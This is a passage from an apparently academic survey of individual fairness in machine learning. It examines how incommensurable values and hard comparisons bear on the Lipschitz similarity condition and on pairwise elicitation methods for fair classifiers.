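For parity, Sahlgren and Laitinen suggest a partial order in which candidates can share a rank if they are equal or on a par. Shared ranks are not enough, though, because parity is not transitive. Connie is on a par with both Alex and Alex+, so all three would have to share a rank, and the output would no longer show that Alex+ is better than Alex. The model would have to record relations between pairs instead of positions in a list.

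A partial order also doesn't distinguish parity from incomparability, since it leaves both kinds of pair unranked. Chang says that partial orderings "underdescribe" the attitudes a rational person can have. The distinction matters if a choice can be justified only between comparable options, as she and many others believe. The recruiters might then be able to justify choosing between candidates who are on a par, but not between incomparable ones.

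Broome's account also leads to a partial order, in which the model ranks a pair only when every acceptable weighting agrees. A designer might want to add the share of weightings that favour Alex. If this share measured how true it is that Alex is better than Connie, the collapsing principle would make Alex better whenever more weightings favoured Alex than Connie. This would restore the full ranking, except for exact ties. Broome avoids this result by denying that degrees of truth form a single scale.

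On Hsieh's account, the model should output bands, which a designer can build from ordinary scores. The boundaries must depend on a judgement about who is top-notch, not on how many names fit on a shortlist. If eight candidates are top-notch, a list of the best five wrongly ranks three of them below the other five.

### Do people judge this way?

The arguments for all these accounts start from what people say about small improvements. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, ran the first surveys on this. They asked 99 people online to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 97 others to compare careers at two law firms. They then added two days of holiday to one option. Of those who had found neither law firm better, 84.7% now preferred the firm with the extra holiday, but 33 of the 42 who had found neither the lawyer's nor the artist's career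 better stayed undecided.

On the last question, only 20 of the 33 said that the lawyer's career was better with the extra holiday than without it. So 20 of the 99 people who saw the hard case showed the full pattern behind the small-improvement argument. The other 13 answered as someone with clumpy values might, although Messerli and Reuter suggest that they may have been inattentive, keen to be consistent or unimpressed by two days off. In a second hard case, a choice between going out with friends and doing sport, 60% of the undecided stayed undecided after a small improvement to one option, and 70.8% of these preferred the improved option to the original.

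The pattern seems to depend on how much is at stake. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, had people name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank, then offered a 5% discount on one. Of those still undecided, 6 of 21 thought the discounted drink was better than the same drink at full price, compared with 3 of 14 for events and 17 of 29 for courses. In separate groups that answered only this last question, 85% to 91% preferred the discount. So people's judgement that A+ is better than A, which looks like the safest premise in the argument, depends on what they were asked first.

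Reuter and Messerli also asked whether tossing a coin was an acceptable way to choose. Chang holds that a coin toss cannot properly settle a hard comparison, and she treats this as a difference between parity and vagueness. Respondents accepted a coin toss about as often in hard cases (15 of 29 for courses) as when a discount had been enough to decide them (14 of 25). But Chang's claim is about what people should do, so a survey of what they find acceptable does not refute it.

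Messerli and Reuter think their results seem to refute Regan. But their surveys offered no answer such as "I don't know", and the later study asked for options that participants "could not tell" apart in value. Regan can therefore read every undecided answer as ignorance. Messerli and Reuter reply that people who failed to detect a slight preference should detect it once one option improves, but this applies only to people who are unsure about a small difference in value. The answers also don't distinguish between the views of Raz, Chang and Broome, because "neither better nor worse" could mean that "better" and "worse" are both false or only that neither is true.

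One of their studies tried to separate incomparability from parity. They asked 71 people who were undecided between law and architecture how many days of holiday would settle their choice, and the average was about nine. They reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, people would choose for the holiday alone, so those who valued holidays more would need fewer days. They found no such correlation (r = −0.07). This is a null result from a small sample, and it concerns an extreme form of incomparability in which no improvement could make the careers comparable. On Raz's account, a much improved Alex could be better than Connie.

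### Experiments with a way out

Economists study the same question as "incomplete preferences", which leave some pairs of options unranked. These are hard to detect in most experiments because people are forced to choose. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) let more than 1,300 participants say that they did not know which of two gambles they preferred. A typical gamble paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day on a future date was a verb, and $14 if it was not. The experimenters used participants' rankings to estimate their preferences, then paid them based on what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they never saw. Participants therefore had a reason to skip any pair on which an answer would make the estimate less accurate.

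In the main sample, 39% of participants skipped at least one comparison, but only about 3% of all comparisons were skipped. When the gambles were more complex, 76% of participants skipped at least once. When the same people had to choose, their choices violated transitivity far more often, and 95% of them reversed at least one strict preference they had stated when free to skip. These reversals clustered on the questions that other participants skipped.

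Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for the source of the gaps. People may be unsure how likely an event is, or unsure how much risk they want to take. In a model of the second kind, which goes back to the economist Robert Aumann, a person has a whole set U of utility functions and ranks gamble p at least as high as gamble q only if

E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U,

where E[u(p)] is the expected utility of p. This has the same form as ranking Alex above Connie only if every acceptable weighting does. Uncertainty about the odds turned out to matter little. Of the participants who were certain of their estimate, 36% still skipped a question, compared with 43% of the rest, and stating the exact odds left the percentage of people who skipped unchanged. Ignorance about the world is therefore not the main cause of these gaps. Ignorance of one's own tastes could be.

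Other experiments find more incompleteness, or find it by other means. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), about half the participants made choices that conflict with a standard class of models in which people can rank all options. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), participants could put off choosing. For most of those who did, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation. The working paper *Difficult Decisions* links signs of incompleteness to deliberate randomising.

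These results concern what people want for themselves, where a person's own verdict carries authority, much as it does in choosing between coffee and tea. Recruiters' verdicts don't have that authority over whether Alex would make a better ethicist than Connie. Regan could still be right that the two can be ranked even if every recruiter found it impossible. Recruiters who all ranked them without hesitation might only be following a habit.

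The experiments are more informative about the data from which models learn. Olson and colleagues' metric relies on experts who must pick one of two answers. If these experts behave like Nielsen and Rigotti's participants, some of their inconsistency comes from pairs they cannot rank, and the method will treat it as error. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well for simple gambles, where gaps in people's rankings are rare, but they expect more inconsistency when the options are more complex.

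## Does incommensurability rule out every distance measure?

A similarity metric can exist even when values are incommensurable. Fleisher's contradiction arises only if a person's distance from the ideal applicant measures their merit, and the Lipschitz condition does not require that. Without this assumption, one can easily write down consistent distances for Bridget and Claire, but some of them have no good justification.

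### The step from indecision to equal distance

The derivation starts from a committee that cannot decide between Bridget and Claire, and the conclusion is that the two are equally far from Alice, the ideal applicant. This step treats distance from Alice as a measure of merit, so that a better applicant is always nearer to her. It also treats the committee's lack of a preference as a judgement that the two are equally good.

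Fleisher rejects that second idea in the case of Adele, whose indecision between two jobs did not make them equally good. By the same reasoning, the committee's indecision doesn't show that Bridget and Claire are equally close to the ideal.

Fleisher could reply that the equality comes from the metric, not the committee. Real numbers obey the trichotomy thesis, so if distance from Alice measures merit, two applicants must be equally far from her whenever neither is better. The derivation would then be a sound proof by contradiction that no metric can both measure merit by closeness to an ideal and match all of the committee's judgments. But this is a problem for individual fairness only if its metric has to measure merit.

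Dwork and colleagues did not assume that incommensurability rules out every distance measure. In a footnote, they remark that a credit score is naturally read as a measure of quality, but that this reading is no longer clear when a metric covers several attributes. They also point out that one advertiser may use a creditworthiness metric to look for people with good credit, while another uses the same metric to look for people with poor credit. Both use the same distances, so we can't tell from the distances who is the better customer. Sahlgren and Laitinen similarly distinguish descriptive similarity from similarity that matters for fairness. A small improvement can increase the descriptive distance between a candidate and a rival without making the candidate better than the rival.

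Fleisher says that the argument would work even if Alice were not ideal, but it is hard to see how. A better applicant is nearer to Alice only if Alice is the ideal. If Alice's record were the same as Claire's original one, the higher test score would move Claire further from Alice.

### Six distances that fit together

Once distance from Alice no longer has to measure merit, the committee's indecision puts no condition on the distances. The improved Claire can still be nearer to Alice than Claire was before. The following numbers are only an illustration:

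| | Bridget | Claire | Improved Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Bridget | | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Claire | | | 0.02 |

The distances are positive and the same in both directions. That leaves the triangle inequality. Four people form four triangles, and in each one the longest side must not exceed the sum of the other two:

- Alice, Bridget and Claire: 0.31 ≤ 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55
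- Alice, Bridget and the improved Claire: 0.30 ≤ 0.29 + 0.25 = 0.54
- Alice, Claire and the improved Claire: 0.31 ≤ 0.29 + 0.02 = 0.31
- Bridget, Claire and the improved Claire: 0.25 ≤ 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27

All four hold, so this is a metric. In the third triangle, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the improved Claire lies on the direct route from Claire to Alice.

The metric also allows the college to rank Bridget either above or below both Claires. Suppose that Alice has a 0.90 chance of admission. The college may give Bridget 0.80, Claire 0.65 and the improved Claire 0.67, or it may give Bridget 0.65, Claire 0.80 and the improved Claire 0.82. Both sets of chances respect all six limits.

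Fleisher therefore goes too far in concluding that incommensurable values make a real-valued similarity measure impossible. But his premises are about accurate metrics, and a consistent set of numbers may still be inaccurate or arbitrary.

### What justifies a distance of 0.25?

Distances from an ideal always produce a full ranking, apart from ties. Here the improved Claire comes first at 0.29, then Bridget at 0.30, then the original Claire at 0.31. Even if the college refuses to read this as a ranking by merit, the order has practical effects. If Alice is certain of admission, the Lipschitz condition guarantees the improved Claire a chance of at least 0.71, Bridget at least 0.70 and the original Claire at least 0.69. Bridget's guarantee lies between the two Claires', although the committee never judged her better than one and worse than the other.

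The college could put all three at 0.30 from Alice, but then twenty extra points would bring Claire no closer to Alice, who is ideal partly because of her test scores. A weaker form of the contradiction therefore remains. A college cannot both give better applicants stronger guarantees and always give equal guarantees to two applicants it cannot rank.

The distance of 0.25 between Bridget and Claire is harder to defend. In this metric, twenty SAT points are a distance of 0.02. If other score differences count in proportion, 0.25 corresponds to 250 points, so the college would be treating the difference between a volunteer and a science prize winner as equal to the difference between scores of 1300 and 1050. It is hard to see why the figure should be 250 points rather than 100 or 400.

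The other distances don't determine how far Bridget is from the two Claires. If she is equally far from both, any distance from 0.01 to 0.59 passes the four checks. The choice matters in practice, because a classifier that gives Bridget 0.80 and Claire 0.65 satisfies the rule at a distance of 0.25 and violates it at 0.10. The college could work out the right distance if volunteering and scientific achievement had a common measure, but if they have none, there is no exchange rate between them to discover.

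Some distances are still clearly wrong. A distance of 0.01 would make Bridget more similar to Claire than Claire is to herself with twenty more points. The committee might be able to defend a range, say from 0.10 to 0.40, but no particular number in it. A gap of 0.50 between the two applicants' chances would then be unfair whichever number the college picked, and a gap of 0.05 would be acceptable. The verdict would depend on an arbitrary choice only for gaps between 0.10 and 0.40. This resembles Broome's account of hard comparisons as vague.

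Methods for building metrics have to set exchange rates between features. Olson and colleagues estimate a Mahalanobis distance, which in its simplest form is the square root of a weighted sum of the squared differences between two people's features. The weights determine how much of one feature offsets a given amount of another.

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses ordinary Euclidean distance, which gives every feature the same weight. The paper acknowledges that choosing a metric generally takes deep knowledge of the case, and uses this one "for simplicity". With equal weights, the exchange rate between features depends on their units, so the choice is not neutral. Unless the designer rescales the data, volunteering counts for much less when it is recorded in days instead of hours.

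### Choosing a metric when only one value matters

Eva argues that nobody has a principled way to choose a similarity metric, even for a task as simple as predicting who will like the next James Bond film. Someone must decide which features make two people similar for this purpose and how much each one counts.

Dwork and colleagues suggested that machine learning could do part of this work. Eva objects that a second algorithm would then help to decide whether the first one is fair, and asks what would make the second one fair. Checking it with the Lipschitz condition would take another metric, which would raise the same question. If we can check it with some other rule, we could presumably use that rule to check the first algorithm too. Without any check, people would have to assume the second algorithm is fair.

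Accuracy does not determine a single metric either. Often, many models predict equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, and each would lead to a different metric.

Dwork and colleagues also suggest letting people say which of their attributes should count. Eva imagines a member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about racial politics and chooses a metric that is insensitive to racial bias. An algorithm that treated this person unfairly because of race could then pass the fairness test.

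This problem and incommensurability, which Eva does not discuss, can each occur without the other. Predicting who will like a film involves a single question, yet equally accurate models may differ on which viewers are alike. An unbiased and agreed procedure for choosing features would not establish how much volunteering is worth a science prize if there were no such amount. On Eva's argument, there may be a correct metric that nobody can identify, whereas Fleisher denies that there is one for tasks like college admissions.

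Eva concludes that the Lipschitz condition is not a genuine criterion of fairness, but only by requiring a general procedure that yields the right metric for every prediction task, which is a demanding standard. Dwork and colleagues would accept an approximation that the public can debate and revise. Checking the second algorithm with a different fairness rule may be "convoluted and artificial", as Eva says, but it is not circular.

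### Setting people far apart

A designer who cannot justify 0.25 might set the distance between Bridget and Claire to 1. Because D never exceeds 1, the rule would then place no limit on how differently the college treats them.

The triangle inequality makes this more costly than it looks. For every third person F, it requires

1 ≤ d(B, F) + d(F, C),

so F must be at least 0.5 from Bridget or at least 0.5 from Claire. In the illustration, Alice is 0.30 from one and 0.31 from the other, which adds up to only 0.61. The designer would have to move at least one of two strong candidates much further from the ideal.

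Another applicant, Fay, has the same grades and test score as Bridget and Claire but has neither volunteered nor won science prizes. She too must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Either volunteering or science prizes alone must then be enough to allow a gap of 50 percentage points in the chance of admission. The designer therefore has to give one of these achievements a very large weight, even though the aim was to avoid weighing them.

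An extreme version of this approach, discussed in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), allows only the distances 0 and 1, so any two people are either equal or as far apart as possible. The triangle inequality then sorts people into groups. Everyone in a group must receive the same chances, and there is no limit on differences between groups. Twenty points therefore can't change Claire's chances if the two Claires belong to the same group, but can change them by any amount if they don't. *Fairness Under Composition* notes that such a metric can still provide useful information about who is equivalent to whom. But a classifier can satisfy it only by treating everyone alike or by separating people into the right groups almost perfectly.

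Large distances also remove protection. Dwork and colleagues describe a metric that splits a population into two distant groups, roughly by credit score. The lower-scoring group contains nine-tenths of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, along with an equal number of people from the majority. A hostile lender could show everyone in the lower-scoring group an advertisement designed to drive them away. It would lose nine-tenths of the minority but only a tenth of the majority, without breaking the Lipschitz condition. A college that set volunteers and scientists far apart would allow similar discrimination if most of the volunteers came from one social group.

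Whether a distance of 1 removes the limit also depends on how the designer measures outcomes. As an alternative to the statistical distance, Dwork and colleagues offer a measure that uses ratios of probabilities and has no maximum. Under this measure, if two people are at a distance of 1, neither person's probability of any outcome may be more than about 2.7 times the other's. If Bridget has a 0.9 chance of admission, her chance of rejection is 0.1, so Claire's chance of rejection can be at most about 0.27. The designer would need a distance much larger than 1 to make the limit negligible.

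### Leaving a pair out

In the original definition, Dwork and colleagues say that d need not be a full metric, so the triangle inequality is optional. A designer could therefore give Bridget and Claire a distance of 1, or no distance at all, without changing any other distance, but some limits would still apply.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that Fay is 0.15 from Bridget and 0.10 from Claire. If Fay's chance of admission is 0.70, Bridget's must be between 0.55 and 0.85, and Claire's between 0.60 and 0.80. Their chances can differ by at most 0.25. The same limit applies whatever Fay's chance is, because

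D(MB, MC) ≤ D(MB, MF) + D(MF, MC) ≤ 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

The first step is the triangle inequality for D, which makes the limit for any two people the length of the shortest route between them, including routes through other people. Methods that compare only some pairs therefore also constrain pairs they don't compare.

The college has arrived at 0.25 again, this time without directly comparing volunteering with science prizes. Bridget and Fay differ only in volunteering, and Fay and Claire differ only in prizes. But assigning both distances still puts the two achievements on one scale, because the Lipschitz condition turns every difference between people into a permitted difference in their chances.

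These numbers are only upper limits on how much applicants' chances can differ, however. For Bridget's and Claire's chances to differ by the full 0.25, Fay's would have to lie between them, so the college would be counting one of the achievements against an applicant. If neither achievement may lower an applicant's chances, Bridget's and Claire's can differ by at most 0.15.

Leaving a pair out also has the odd result that who else applies can affect how similarly the college must treat two applicants. This happens because Dwork and colleagues apply the condition to the real people in a population, not to every possible record. If no other applicant connects Bridget with Claire, the college may admit one and reject the other without breaking the rule, but it may not do so if Fay applies. A full metric avoids this because the distance between Bridget and Claire is already no greater than the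 length of any route through a third person.

To free Bridget and Claire completely, the designer would have to remove or lengthen enough other distances that every route between them added up to at least 1. If many applicants in a large pool combine some volunteering with some scientific work, that could mean giving up many comparisons that nobody finds difficult.

### Distances between people and distances between predictions

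Fleisher's objection concerns d, the distance between people. Räz's 2022 preprint describes it both as a problem with requiring distances between all individuals and as a problem with assuming that predictions are commensurable. The version published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024 keeps only the point about predictions. There Räz writes that requiring a metric on predictions may be too strong if some are incommensurable, and that a weaker formal condition may then be appropriate.

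If the predictions are chances of admission, the distance between them is easy to measure, whatever values the college has. Fleisher also says that probabilities make the outcome distance easier to define, and directs the incommensurability objection at the similarity metric.

Statistical distance can be calculated even when the outcomes are of very different kinds. Suppose a college can offer an applicant a place in medicine, a place in music or no place. One applicant is certain to get medicine, another is certain to get music and a third is certain to be rejected. The statistical distance between any two of them is 1. This calculation doesn't require comparing medicine with music, but it ignores that rejection may be much worse than a place on the other course. A measure that took this into account would need distances between the outcomes themselves, so the designer would have to decide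 how far medicine is from music.

Räz's concern matters most when the prediction is a score for merit, such as an applicant's suitability for a job. Any two scores either rank the applicants or tie them, even if the applicants are incomparable in merit. A prediction in another form, such as a partial order, could leave them unranked. But a partial order doesn't supply a number for the left-hand side of the Lipschitz condition, so the condition would need a new way to compare outcomes.

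Changing the form of the predictions would not justify the distance of 0.25 between Bridget and Claire, so a college that accepts both objections must also change its fairness rule.

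## Which fairness rules need distances for only some pairs?

Between 2017 and 2020, several computer scientists proposed ways to apply individual fairness without specifying a distance for every pair. Most wanted to spare people hard questions, such as how far apart two applicants are on a scale from 0 to 1. They were not concerned with incommensurable values, but a method that needs judgements about only some pairs might also accommodate pairs that nobody can compare. That depends on how the method treats a pair without a judgement. Some methods put no limit on the classifier for that pair, while others infer an answer from the rest of the data.

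### Judgements about particular pairs

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, replaced the metric with a list of judgements. They present a stakeholder with two people, A and B, and offer four answers:

- The classifier must treat A and B alike.
- It must treat A at least as well as B.
- It must treat B at least as well as A.
- It may treat them differently, with no constraint.

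Treating A at least as well as B means giving A at least as high a probability of the good outcome. The Lipschitz condition cannot express this, because it limits how much the two probabilities can differ regardless of which is higher.

These answers suit Fleisher's admissions committee. It can require that the improved Claire do at least as well as the original Claire, and choose "no constraint" when comparing Bridget with either Claire. If the two Claires have admission chances of 0.70 and 0.71, Bridget's chance can be anything from 0 to 1. Fleisher's contradiction does not arise because none of the answers is a number. The answers need not obey the triangle inequality or even be consistent with each other.

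The classifier still gives Bridget a score, which ranks her against both Claires. Stakeholders might also have different reasons for choosing "no constraint", such as thinking that the two people are incomparable, or that they are so different that any gap between their scores would be fair.

The method allows for constraints that the classifier cannot fully satisfy in two ways. First, it applies a tolerance to every pair. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with the tennis player James Blake, who said he had got away with worse than the outburst for which an umpire penalised Serena Williams in 2018. Suppose that Blake escapes a penalty 80% of the time and Williams 50%, and that a stakeholder thinks Williams should do at least as well. The gap of 0.3 exceeds a tolerance of 0.1 by 0.2. Second, the method limits the average excess over all the pairs, weighting each constraint by the share of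 stakeholders who asked for it.

When stakeholders disagree about which of two people is better, this weighting favors treating the two alike. Suppose half of a panel says that Bridget should do at least as well as Claire, and the other half says the reverse. With no tolerance, the penalty is half the gap between their chances, whoever is ahead. The penalty would be the same if half the panel had asked for equal treatment and the other half had chosen "no constraint".

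### What 43 students said about defendants

Jung and colleagues tried a simpler version on 43 undergraduates. Each student judged 50 random pairs of records of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the records to investigate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, past offences and the severity of the current charge, but not whether police had arrested the person again within two years.

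The students were asked only whether the classifier should treat the two defendants equally, so they could not choose among all four answers. They could constrain as few pairs as they liked, but they had no separate way to decline a comparison. A student could answer "not equally" because one defendant seemed clearly more dangerous or because the student had no idea how to compare them, and either way the answer put no limit on the classifier. The study therefore cannot show how often people found a pair impossible to compare.

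In total, the students asked for equal treatment in 1,432 cases, two-thirds of their answers. For each student, an algorithm then looked for the most accurate classifier that satisfied that student's constraints. Without constraints, the error rate was 32%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some students' constraints could be met only by moving steadily towards random guessing, while others' allowed much fairer predictions with a small loss of accuracy. At a tolerance of 0.3, the correlation between the number of constraints and the error rate was 0.69, but error rates still varied by nearly eight percentage points among students with about 16 constraints each.

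When Jung and colleagues pooled all the constraints, they could keep the 32% error rate while violating the average constraint by only about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. We can't tell from the students' yes-or-no answers whether those constraints came from the pairs they found hardest to judge. Jung and colleagues call the results preliminary and warn against basing policy on them, since the students were not among the people affected by COMPAS.

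### Auditors who object after the fact

In another approach, the classifier makes decisions first, and people then judge whether any pair received unfairly different treatment. Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, traces this approach to a 2018 paper by Gillen and colleagues, who thought an auditor might recognise unfairness without being able to state a metric. Their auditor had to report every violation, and they assumed that the auditor's hidden distances followed a Mahalanobis formula, the kind that Olson and colleagues estimate. In 2020, Bechavod, Jung and Wu dropped that assumption and required the auditor to report only one violation per round of decisions. Bechavod and Roth added majority voting by panels of auditors in 2023.

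The auditors never state a distance, but the mathematics still gives them one for every pair. If x receives a higher score than y, auditor j objects when

score of x − score of y > d_j(x, y) + α,

where d_j is the auditor's implicit distance and α is a small margin. The distances must be symmetric and lie between 0 and 1, but they need not obey the triangle inequality. An auditor who never objects to a pair has a distance of 1 for it. Someone who cannot compare Bridget with Claire can therefore stay silent without having to move any other applicant further away, although objections to other pairs may still limit the gap between these two.

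This also works for an auditor whose judgement is vague. If the auditor finds any distance from 0.10 to 0.40 between Bridget and Claire defensible, they can object only to gaps above 0.40. They then act as if the distance were 0.40, but need not believe that it is.

Bechavod extends the method to panels with any monotone voting rule, under which an additional objection never cancels the panel's objection. For each pair, such a panel behaves like a single auditor. For example, a panel might decide by simple majority among five auditors whose implicit distances for a pair are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 1. Ignoring the margin α, the panel objects whenever the gap exceeds 0.20, as the third auditor would.

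The fifth auditor may have stayed silent because the two people seemed incomparable, but the rule counts that silence as a vote that the gap is fair. If three of the five auditors could not compare the pair, the panel would never object, however unfair the other two found the decision. To treat "I can't compare them" differently from "this is fair", the panel would need to record the two answers separately.

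Bechavod proves that the number of rounds with a violation grows no faster than T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so violations become rarer over time. Ignoring constant factors, this allows violations in 1,000 of 10,000 rounds. The 2020 method guaranteed only T^(7/9). Both guarantees concern how fast the system learns, and auditors find a violation only after the system has made the decision.

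### Fairness graphs

Like Jung and colleagues, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) collected judgements before training, but in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* they used the judgements to change the data from which a classifier learns. They observe that an expert may be sure that two people are equally deserving without being able to give a formula for it. In their example, programming-languages researchers typically have fewer citations than machine-learning researchers, but a recruiter may know that a less-cited researcher in the first field is just as strong as a highly cited one in the second.

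Lahoti and colleagues record such judgements in a fairness graph, which links people who deserve similar treatment. Most pairs can remain unlinked. Judges can say directly whether two people are similar, or they can sort people into classes, in which case the graph links everyone in the same class. For groups that they call "incomparable", judges rank the people within each group, and the method links people from different groups who fall in the same quantile, such as the top tenth.

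Lahoti and colleagues use "incomparable" to mean that people find it hard to compare members of the two groups without bias. They assume that people in the same quantile are equally deserving. Philosophers use the word differently, and two people who were incomparable in Chang's sense could not be equally deserving.

The next step gives each person i a new set of coordinates, z_i, chosen to minimise

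(1 − γ) Σ ‖z_i − z_j‖² X_ij + γ Σ ‖z_i − z_j‖² F_ij.

Here F_ij is 1 if the fairness graph links i and j, and 0 otherwise. X_ij is positive if i and j are near neighbours in the original data, and larger the nearer they are. γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the fairness graph relative to the data. A further condition stops the method from putting everyone at the same point. Any ordinary classifier can then learn from the new coordinates.

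The method therefore produces distances for all pairs, including those without a link, although it needs judgements about only a few. If Bridget and Claire had similar records, the first sum would pull them together. Records count as similar here when the Euclidean distance between their features is small, leaving out protected attributes such as race. Even if Bridget and Claire were not near neighbours, each would get coordinates, and so a distance from everyone else. New applicants, whom no judge has seen, get their coordinates from the same formula.

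### Three tests without a way to decline

Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. No human judge compared any pair of people in any of them, so none had the chance to decline a comparison.

The first was a simulation of 1,000 applicants to graduate school, in which one group had inflated scores because its members could afford coaching and repeated tests. A computer model stood in for the judge and answered yes or no to each pair. In one test, answers for about 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs were enough to reach 90% consistency. Consistency measures how similar the predictions are for people linked in the fairness graph, with 100% meaning identical.

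The second data set covered 1,993 communities in the United States, and the task was to predict which were violent. Lahoti and colleagues collected residents' ratings of safety, from one to five stars, for about 1,500 of them and used the average ratings to link communities in a graph. Residents rated their own neighbourhoods, so nobody had to judge whether two places were alike. Consistency reached 68% with all the available ratings and 59% with a tenth of them. Rival methods that received the same ratings as extra data did no better than using the unmodified data. The gain came with less accurate predictions and less consistent treatment of communities with similar records. Lahoti and colleagues warn that residents tend to think well of their own areas, which may bias the graph.

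For the third test, they used 8,803 records from the COMPAS data. They ranked African-American defendants and all other defendants separately by COMPAS score, then linked people in the same quantile of the two rankings. Their method did about as well as competing methods on consistency. It did better on group fairness, since error rates and shares of positive predictions were nearly equal in the two groups.

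Linking people at the same quantile of their own groups should make a rule that looks individual amount to selecting an equal share of each group. Each group has the same share of its members in every quantile, so if treatment depends only on a person's quantile, the same share of each group is selected. Dwork and colleagues had found this standard inadequate on its own.

In the COMPAS data, 55% of the African-American defendants were arrested again, compared with 41% of the others, so the people linked across groups by matching quantiles cannot all have had equal rates of re-arrest. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that their graph treats such people as similar "irrespective of their true risk". They defend this as a way to counter the past subordination of one group by another. This is a moral reason for treating the groups alike, and it doesn't depend on finding that their members are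 equally risky. Arrest records may also reflect biased policing.

### Equal percentile, equal merit

Percentile matching had appeared two years earlier in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection* (Kearns, Roth and Wu, 2017). Kearns, Roth and Wu asked how a university department should fill three posts that are open to any field. Citation counts and even the style of recommendation letters vary between fields, so raw scores are a poor guide. They instead compare each candidate with others in the same field.

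Suppose a machine-learning researcher has 2,000 citations and a programming-languages researcher has 600. The first has more citations than 90% of candidates in machine learning, and the second has more than 95% of candidates in programming languages. The second therefore ranks higher by percentile, despite having fewer citations. If the second had also been at 90%, the two would have been exactly equal by percentile.

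Kearns and colleagues define a candidate's quality as this percentile. They therefore assume, rather than show, that equal percentiles mean equal merit. The assumption fails if one field attracts stronger people than another. The result also depends on how the department draws the boundaries between fields. For example, the programming-languages researcher might be ahead of 95% of that field but only 80% of all computer scientists.

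Percentiles also rank everyone, apart from ties. If the admissions committee puts Bridget ahead of 85% of volunteers and Claire ahead of 84% of young scientists, Bridget ranks higher. If a small improvement lifts Claire to 86%, she overtakes Bridget, although the committee was undecided between them both times. The method matches the best volunteers with the best scientists, and so on down the line, which sets how much volunteering is worth a science prize without anyone having to judge it.

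In practice, the true percentiles are also unknown. If five people apply in a field, the best is ahead of four out of five, whether the year is strong or weak. Kearns and colleagues show that a department cannot guarantee to hire the truly best candidates from such data. A weaker requirement is that, in almost any pool that might arise, the department never gives a worse candidate a higher chance than a better one. To meet this requirement, it has to give everyone the same chance. Allowing small departures from the requirement makes a good selection possible when the pools are large.

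In *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection*, Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues (2022) question whether a candidate has a fixed amount of merit. They imagine a firm choosing an engineering team of two. Bob, Carlos and David are among the candidates, and David works well only with Carlos. With David, Carlos is worth 1 to the firm and Bob 0. With another colleague, who gets on with both, Bob is worth 2 and Carlos 1. The better choice between Bob and Carlos therefore depends on who else is on the team, which no percentile can show. This problem differs from incommensurability because every team in the example has a numerical value.

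### Averages over many pairs

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, keep numerical distances but ask experts for only a small random sample of them. No method can guarantee fair treatment for every pair from such a sample, so they apply the Lipschitz condition to averages over sets of pairs, called "comparison sets". In each set, the average gap between two people's predictions may exceed the average distance between them by at most a small error.

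A set could contain, for example, every pair of one person from group P and one from group Q. But if P has better credit on average, a lender could satisfy this condition while treating even the unqualified members of P better than the qualified members of Q. Kim and colleagues therefore use many overlapping sets, such as all those that can be defined by a short rule about people's features. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million roughly doubles it.

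If the distances in a set are small, most pairs in it get some protection. Suppose the average distance is 0.02 and the permitted error is 0.03. The average gap in predictions is then at most 0.05, so no more than a quarter of the pairs can have a gap above 0.20. This limit doesn't determine which pairs those are, so the gap between Bridget and Claire could be large if enough other gaps were small.

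The method doesn't allow for an expert who cannot compare two people. If the sample includes Bridget and Claire, the expert must give a distance, which may contain random error but must be right on average. Kim and colleagues don't require the distances to form a metric, but they do assume that every pair has a distance. If experts could skip hard pairs, the distances of the easier pairs would determine the limit for the whole set, including the skipped pairs.

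### From a few questions to a full metric

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, tried to recover the metric itself from the answers of a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field. The method relies on the fact that estimated distances preserve individual fairness as long as none exceeds the true distance, because a classifier that respects a smaller limit also respects the true one.

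It starts with one person, r, as a reference point. The arbiter answers questions such as "is r more similar to x or to y?", and a computer uses the answers to sort everyone by distance from r. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for a few people in the list, and the computer fills in the rest. The estimated distance between any two people is

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|,

which, by the triangle inequality, is never more than d(x, y). The arbiter can repeat this with other reference points, and the method keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

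In the admissions example, this gives a distance for the pair that the committee could not compare. If Alice is the reference point, with Bridget 0.30 from her and Claire 0.31, the estimated distance between Bridget and Claire is 0.01. Adding Fay from the earlier example as a second reference point, 0.15 from Bridget and 0.10 from Claire, raises the estimate to 0.05. The college must then keep Bridget's and Claire's chances of admission within five percentage points of each other, although nobody has compared the two. If their true distance were 0.25, this limit would be stricter than necessary but safe. If they have no true distance, the estimate cannot be an underestimate, and the college would be treating them almost alike without a reason.

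In a second version, the arbiter can say that a comparison is "too close to call", but only if the difference is below a certain size. Above that size, the arbiter must give the right answer. This model does not fit someone who remains undecided after a large improvement to one option, as people often do in hard choices.

Ilvento notes that arbiters may disagree because society has no settled view of who is similar, and suggests that a fair procedure may then be better than a rule about outcomes. If arbiters agree but a computer cannot learn to reproduce their judgements, Ilvento thinks people may need to stay involved, because automating sensitive decisions is "a privilege and not a right".

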